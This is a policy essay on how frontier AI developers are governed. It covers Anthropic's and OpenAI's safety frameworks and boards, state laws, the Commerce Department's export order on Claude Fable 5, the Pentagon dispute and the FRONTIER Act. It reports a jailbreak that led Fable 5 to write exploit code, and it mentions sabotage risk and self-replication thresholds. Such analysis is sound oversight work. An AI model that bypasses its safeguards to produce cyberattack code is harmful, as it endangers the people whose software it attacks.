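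Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes were small, and some made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. But on May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. That reasoning may well be right, but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to the change.

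In its October 2024 update, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that it had missed some of its own requirements. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the testing interval to six months. It deserves credit for disclosing lapses that outsiders would probably not have found. A regulated company, however, would have needed a regulator to agree that the risk was minimal and to approve the longer interval.

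### One commitment dropped and two kept

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on February 24, removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 also turned one of the more demanding security standards, meant to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

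A change to one threshold had more immediate effects. Anthropic's old policy required a special written case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic determined that its new Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, set at a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and no longer had to write the case. Some of the same analysis now appears in the company's regular Risk Reports.

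Anthropic's pause commitment was always weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Williams and Freund trace the warning to an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but the policy's second version extended it to cases where a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund first disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favorably, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports.

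Anthropic has kept other commitments. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage by each later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on February 10. A report takes fairly little work, so the ASL-3 protections, which took a great deal, are a harder test. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 in May 2025 when it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, and version 3.0 keeps them whatever competitors do. But the company could still sell the model with those protections in place, whereas a pause would have left it with nothing new to sell.

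### Who can see whether the company complies

Outsiders learn about compliance mostly from the company itself. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes the dangers of its models and explains why the company went ahead with them. Anthropic chooses what to redact but must disclose that it has made redactions. The policy requires outside review only when the report covers a model that meets the very high threshold for automating AI research and the redactions also keep readers from judging the conclusions. The trust can ask for a review in other cases.

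Employees are a further check, because at least 200 of them receive the unredacted report and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm examines whether the company followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether its models are safe. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found systemic opacity across the industry and recommended combining companies' expertise with independent checks of their safety claims.

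Both Anthropic and OpenAI gave more outsiders inside access in the autumn of 2026. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access much like that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

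OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in mid-November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Voluntary outside assessments could expose things a company would prefer to leave out of a summary. An assessor at Quillon, an invented company, might find an internal memo with an alarming test result. But the assessor would be there by agreement, which Quillon could decline to renew. If the assessor found a serious fault, it could tell the managers and publish its findings, but it could not make them hold the model back. Its report would also be of little use if it came out in five weeks and Quillon released the model in three.

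### Who can act on a breach inside Anthropic

Anthropic's employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to investigate them and tell the board about serious ones. Only the executives, the directors and whoever can replace the directors have real power over a breach. Anthropic set out who can replace the directors in its October 26, 2026 filing to sell shares to the public.

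The filing divides control between two special shares, neither of which carries a right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust has seats for five trustees, who are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four current trustees: Neil Shah, a global health executive; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

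A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, and if they cannot reach a majority, it follows the public shareholders' vote. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders can give away most of their wealth without losing control, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake in Anthropic.

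Together the two shares protect the company from investors who might want it to spend less on safety, but they give no comparable protection against the founders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, so it would have to work through the directors it elects. In early October one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

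The trust's position is also less secure than its majority suggests. Its governing agreement was not public before the filing. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This protects the trust from outside investors better than before, but the people whose work it is supposed to check could overrule it.

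### OpenAI's foundation and its undertakings to two states

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it reorganized in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they could bargain over the terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the new for-profit company's directors and can also remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.

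The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even one that OpenAI's own framework would allow. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI also has to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

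On paper, this committee has a stronger power over a dangerous model than any federal agency. If Quillon had such a committee, it could block the release of the pathogen model that afternoon. But its members would have to be willing to do so, and most of the foundation's directors can also sit on the company's board. The undertakings required only two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board after the first year.

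OpenAI's board has already found that such a power can be hard to use. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it had lost confidence in his candor. It had a clear legal right to do this, but more than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. The dispute wasn't about a breach of a safety framework, and the directors explained themselves poorly. Even so, a board that polices a company depends on its staff and investors, who can threaten to leave or withdraw their money.

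The attorneys general do not depend on OpenAI in that way, which makes the undertakings firmer than an ordinary company policy. The undertakings are still open to renegotiation. A critic quoted by Fortune expected that OpenAI might ask to change the 2025 agreement if its structure made it harder to sell shares at a good price.

### How a private promise becomes enforceable

A promise in a safety framework is not automatically a legal duty. It can become one through a contract, a corporate charter, laws against deception, or a statute that requires a company to follow its own framework.

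The parties to a contract can enforce it. If Quillon promises a hospital chain that it will test each model before an update, the chain can sue if Quillon does not. A person harmed by the model, a rival, or a worried scientist usually cannot sue under that contract. The parties can also agree to drop the promise.

A charter has a similar limit. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's filing warns investors that the company's decisions may conflict with their financial interests. The duty to balance these interests protects directors who choose to delay a model, but it seldom forces them to. Only shareholders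 with a large enough stake can sue over the balance. For a listed company, the minimum is 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bars unfair or deceptive acts in commerce, and it covers promises companies make to the public. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has used Section 5 against technology companies that broke promises about privacy. In 2011 it charged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted an order that barred further deception. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

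The FTC could bring a similar case against a developer that advertised tests it never ran. For a first deception, it can normally get an order to stop but not a fine. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is easy for privacy and harder for the security of model weights. Vague language such as "we aim to" also protects a company. Section 5 doesn't stop a company from openly changing its policy. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it announced the change and gave its reasons, so a claim that it deceived customers after that would be very weak.

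### State laws that make developers follow their frameworks

Three states have gone further by making the framework itself a legal requirement. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and comply with it. It also forbids materially false statements about that compliance. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois also requires independent audits. The reporting deadlines and penalties below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compared the three states' measures before Illinois enacted its law.

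| Law | Date | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | $3 million for violations after the first | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | 72 hours | $3 million for violations after the first | Every year |

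Under these laws, a state attorney general can now take a developer to court for ignoring its own framework, but the developer still decides most of what the framework contains. Suppose Quillon's framework requires filters against biological misuse that need another eight weeks of work, and its rival is three weeks from release. Quillon can adopt a weaker framework, publish it with a justification within 30 days as California requires, and release the model. California could penalize Quillon for breaking the old framework while it was in force, or for lying about the new one, but SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety that would make the weaker version unlawful.

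A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the document the state enforces. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that separate documents cover requirements under laws such as SB 53, and the company has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. This separation is sensible, because a company that faced penalties for missing every ambitious goal would set easier ones. But it also means that breaking the better-known *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not necessarily break SB 53.

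The wording of a developer's framework can matter as much as the statute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when that capability occurred with long-range autonomy, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. When an agency writes the rule, a company cannot resolve an ambiguity by explaining what it intended the rule to mean.

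The penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A public finding that it had broken the law would probably hurt it more than the fine. Broadband Breakfast reports that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, which reduced industry resistance and probably kept out duties the companies considered too expensive. Whether Congress should preempt these laws is a separate dispute.

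### What developers can do better than an agency

A developer can correct its own rules faster than an agency can. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers noticed that its new threshold for AI research could mean two things. The company published a clearer definition 37 days later. An agency would still have been drafting its notice of the proposed change at that point.

Developers also know their models better than anyone else. Their staff can examine a model during training, read its internal records and try a new test the same day. The government's testing center sees only what companies agree to show it. An agency with so little access might well have written the wrong rule in 2023. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards if a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that those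 signs didn't justify the stricter safeguards. If a federal regulation had included that requirement, every developer might have spent 2025 complying with it even though Anthropic had dropped it.

Williams and Freund note that companies' own frameworks also served as a foundation for public rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and parts of European law. Legislators would have found it much harder to require a safety framework if nobody had written one. This is a good argument for letting companies experiment and for making public rules easy to revise. It is a weaker argument for leaving the final decision to the company, since an agency can use a developer's knowledge and keep the power to overrule the developer.

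### When compliance is costly and rivals are free to ignore the rule

Critics of self-regulation often argue that it fails when compliance is expensive and competitors do not have to comply. Anthropic now accepts much of this argument in its policy. The company says it cannot commit on its own to the safeguards it recommends for the industry, and it expects the best way to get them is for third parties to govern all relevant developers.

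The other two frameworks have similar exceptions. OpenAI's April 2025 edition lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In its February 2025 edition, Google DeepMind warned that it might adopt the protocols only if other organizations adopted similar ones. A federal rule would also apply to rivals, and it would have no such exception unless the agency wrote one.

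An appendix to Anthropic's policy commits the company to delaying a model capable of automating AI research in two cases. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay the model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In the first case it has time to wait, and in the second its rivals already carry similar burdens. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but the appendix does not commit it to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, where a binding rule would be most useful.

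The evidence doesn't support the broadest version of the critics' claim. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections, although they were expensive and no law required its rivals to match them. It gave up the pause commitment before competition had forced it to choose, writing that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so nobody knows whether it would have paused. There were also reasons for the rewrite besides competition. Karnofsky argued that nobody could yet meet the highest security standards, and the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered a pause.

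The record suggests that developers will pay for safeguards that let them keep selling, especially when customers and employees value them, but are reluctant to commit unconditionally to falling behind competitors. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes more about its decisions than its competitors do and presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. A company that cared less about safety would probably drop a costly rule sooner and might not disclose that it had done so.

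## What existing statutes already allow

The government may be able to use existing laws to compel developers who will not bind themselves. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models from the public. The order is the clearest case so far of the federal government forcing a frontier developer to do this, and the best available evidence for Jay Clayton's view that existing laws can deal with harms from AI. If he is right, Congress has little reason to grant new powers.

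### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5 was released with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners, only for defensive cybersecurity. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company had given the government a preview and worked with it to reduce the risks.

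Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the warning reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

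At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to let foreign nationals use either model without a license from the department. The ban applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

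Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Billing addresses would not have helped much, because the export rules count a foreign student in Ohio as a foreign national but not an American living in Paris. So the company switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would comply but disagreed with the directive. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process, and that the directive did not follow one.

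The two sides describe the danger very differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the flaw could make a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said it had seen only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. According to one report, based on a single source, officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this with the company (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Lutnick's letter contained nothing that would help an outsider choose between these accounts.

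### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. He had decided that safeguards were adequate for certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he dropped the license requirement for a list of organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed off. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which OpenAI called a short-term step. The treatment of Anthropic probably made that request harder to refuse.

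Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, after 18 days of restrictions. According to the German broadcaster DW, which cited a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, he did so after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other things. Anthropic's own post lists four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and staff to help test them.
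- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company says researchers at the government's testing center examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

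It is hard to say whether the order made anyone safer. Anthropic ran the exploit test on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, making Fable 5 unavailable barely hindered foreign attackers, and it deprived hospitals and software companies of a tool they used for defense. The order did lead to a faster fix and closer cooperation, which the June framework had left to each developer's choice.

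### The legal grounds

Lutnick's June letter was what exporters call an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, usually regulates through published rules and lists. It can also write privately to one company to require a license for a particular export, with immediate effect and without notice and comment. The bureau has done this fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025. Lutnick's letter was both an order to a named company and an approval requirement, and it was broader than any before it.

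Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The section helps the government because it mentions informing a person that a license is required as one way to impose these controls. But it applies to technologies that agencies have identified through an interagency process. Four House members, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, asked whether Commerce had followed that process and given public notice (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

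The other source was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. A model that finds unknown software flaws would plainly interest those services. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, accepts that the concern had a factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use this ground for a license requirement that covers every foreign person in every country. Such a requirement includes people with no apparent link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant with a Claude subscription.

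### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds require an export or a similar transfer. A Claude user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on those servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since, and Mayer Brown notes that the bureau still had them on its website in June.

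Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds more support for this objection in the regulations. When a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreigner, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. But in 2016 the bureau said potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work backward from it to the source code.

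Commerce could reply that access to a frontier model reveals more than access to ordinary software. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Alternatively, as Rozenshtein suggests, the model's answers might count as technology when they contain information needed to build controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. That theory could justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters do not work, which the two sides dispute.

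In January 2026 the House acted as though Commerce lacked this power, passing the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign customers' remote use of controlled technology. The bill had not become law when Commerce sent its letter. The vote doesn't prove that Commerce lacked the authority, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Still, the bureau would struggle to argue that it had the authority, because its own website carries three opinions to the contrary. Its authority over the weights themselves is much stronger.

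No court is known to have ruled on the theory. Anthropic obeyed the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers sued on June 23. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, it asked the federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company alleges that the government exceeded its authority under the 2018 act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed, so the government has a good argument that the case is moot.

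The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but it cannot bring the usual claim that a decision was arbitrary.

Even if the courts upheld the letter in full, it would be a poor tool for dealing with Quillon's pathogen model. Commerce could require Quillon to get a license for foreign users, but if Quillon had verified its customers' citizenship, it could keep selling to Americans, including one who wanted to grow the pathogen. Fable 5 became unavailable in the United States only because Anthropic could not separate its users by citizenship, and any developer worried about another letter can build a system that does. If Quillon published the model's weights instead,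 the export rules' exception for widely disseminated software might exempt them entirely. Commerce could attach testing or security conditions to a license, but it would have to negotiate with one company at a time, and the conditions on Quillon would not bind its rival.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to keep the military supplied. The act lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. Section 705 also lets the government demand information from companies and inspect their records.

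President Biden used the Defense Production Act in an October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold many current bills also use, to report on their training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Critics objected that Congress had written the act to secure supplies, not to monitor product safety. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but never finalized it, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. If Congress had written the reporting duty into law, it would have survived the change of president.

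The Defense Production Act is probably the best existing statute for gathering information, but it does not set a safety standard. A developer could report an alarming test result and release the model the same day. The act's main power is also poorly suited to restricting developers, because it makes companies supply things. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act to make it provide Claude without restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records the episode.

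Most of the act is also temporary. Congress renews it every few years, and a 2018 law extended it to September 30, 2025. Its main powers can therefore be used in December 2026 only if a later extension is still in force.

### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can block or regulate many transactions involving foreigners. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs.

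The ruling leaves in place the power to prohibit a foreign transaction, which a president would need to cut off a model's foreign users. But it makes claiming large new powers under a statute's general words riskier. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the principle that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates a power of such economic importance. A president who claimed that the word "regulate" covered safety standards for AI models would face that objection.

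The act's advantage over export law is that officials might not have to show that using a model is an export, since the Treasury Department has already used the act to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. However, the Berman Amendment bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. Legion's lawyers have already made this argument. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

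A related order, Executive Order 13873 of 2019, covers foreign technology in American communications and information systems. It might help against a Chinese model sold in the United States, but it is poorly suited to an American model sold abroad. A sale by Quillon to a customer in Ohio would usually fall outside all of these powers, however dangerous the model was.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

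Hegseth carried out a different threat he had made at the February meeting. The dispute had begun in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the courts have so far disagreed about them.

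Section 3252 of title 10 lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems because of a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. On August 27 the California court ruled that Hegseth had misused it. The court held that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that nothing in the section let him ban military contractors from unrelated business with the company. It also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

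The statute requires a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the government's record before the court did not show which measures the Pentagon had considered. The entire rationale came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who is now also a member of the Super Intelligence Force. Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat on March 2, and two days later he sent the company draft contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

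The second statute, section 4713 of title 41, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's designation under it, by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, and that the company's good intentions do not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the question as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges viewed the case as a contract dispute, whereas the California court had viewed it as retaliation. They also accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear the company afterward.

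Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had announced no decision by early December.

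Even on the appeals court's reading, the designation only lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in work for the department. Anthropic can still sell Claude to banks, schools and the general public. The judges doubted that the designation had done the company much harm, noting that its reported valuation had since passed $900 billion.

It would also be an odd basis for AI safety, since Hegseth used it to punish a developer for keeping limits on its model. A later secretary could perhaps use section 4713 against a developer whose weak security exposed its model to tampering. But the developer would again lose only military business. Quillon could accept that loss, especially if the pathogen model was selling well elsewhere.

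### Fast, but without a standard or an end date

The best argument for improvising is that the powers already exist. Anthropic released Fable 5 on a Tuesday and had to withdraw it that Friday. No new rule or statute could have come that quickly. Hoefer points out that a government cannot take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so waiting for certainty may mean acting too late. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, going without two models for 18 days was a small sacrifice.

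That argument is much weaker for routine oversight, and it does not justify everything that was missing in June. Nobody outside the government knew what standard Anthropic had failed. Under one standard Hoefer describes, officials could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something existing tools do not. Under the other, they could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, which would cover nearly every frontier model. Anthropic had a strong defense under the first standard and almost none under the second. No published rule connected the government's test findings to a restriction, so another developer reading about the June order could not have worked out how to avoid being restricted.

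The government also disclosed little to the public. It did not release the first letter, which became public when Bloomberg obtained it. On June 18, the House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, including who had tested the model and whether officials had measured its competitors the same way. In August, senators were still complaining, in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), that the department and Anthropic had negotiated out of public view.

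The secrecy hurt the government too. Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Just Security noted that some suspected the administration of singling Anthropic out. Without a stated standard or published evidence, officials had no good way to show that they would have treated OpenAI or Google the same.

Anthropic also had no hearing. If Sacks is right, officials did ask it to fix the problem first, so the letter may not have come as a complete surprise. But an informal request is a poor substitute for a chance to answer the evidence before someone other than the accusing official. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models might have changed the decision, but it appeared on the day the controls ended. A hearing might also have produced a narrower remedy. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing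 and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no proportionate remedies for a security flaw in a model. In this case, an order to block one technique by a set date might have been enough, since Anthropic eventually blocked it.

Finally, the license requirement had no stated end date, so the House members had to ask what would persuade the department to withdraw it and who would decide. It ended when Lutnick was satisfied, on terms that apply only to Anthropic. Congress can avoid this and still let an agency act quickly, as it did when it limited pipeline security directives to 90 days unless the oversight board ratifies them.

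## The power to make binding rules

The June order to Anthropic was not based on a published standard. Congress can use a clause called a rulemaking grant to let an agency make rules that set standards in advance. A workable grant specifies who must obey the rules, what subjects they may cover, what goal they must serve, how and by when the agency must issue them, and who may update them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced by Reps. Obernolte and Trahan in July, addresses all of these points, some much better than others.

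### Who has to follow the rules

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. The two higher tiers depend on revenue and spending, which the bill counts over the previous 36 months and across affiliated companies.

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
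|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its risk controls are adequate |

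*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape."

A developer moves up a tier only if it meets both tests. Suppose Quillon has spent $8 billion on its models in three years but has only just started selling them and has earned $30 million. It stays in the lowest tier, so it must publish a report on its pathogen model at release but doesn't need a safety framework or an auditor. A rival with the same model and $60 million in revenue needs both. Revenue is a poor measure of danger. It's also not a very good measure of whether a company can afford to comply, since a laboratory can raise billions from investors before it has a product.

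### A threshold that can only go up

Legislators like computing thresholds because a developer can measure computing precisely and estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that when President Biden's 2023 order adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 or fewer. The threshold therefore covered future models whose abilities were still unknown. Utah's HB 286 used the same figure but died in the state senate after the White House told senators it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

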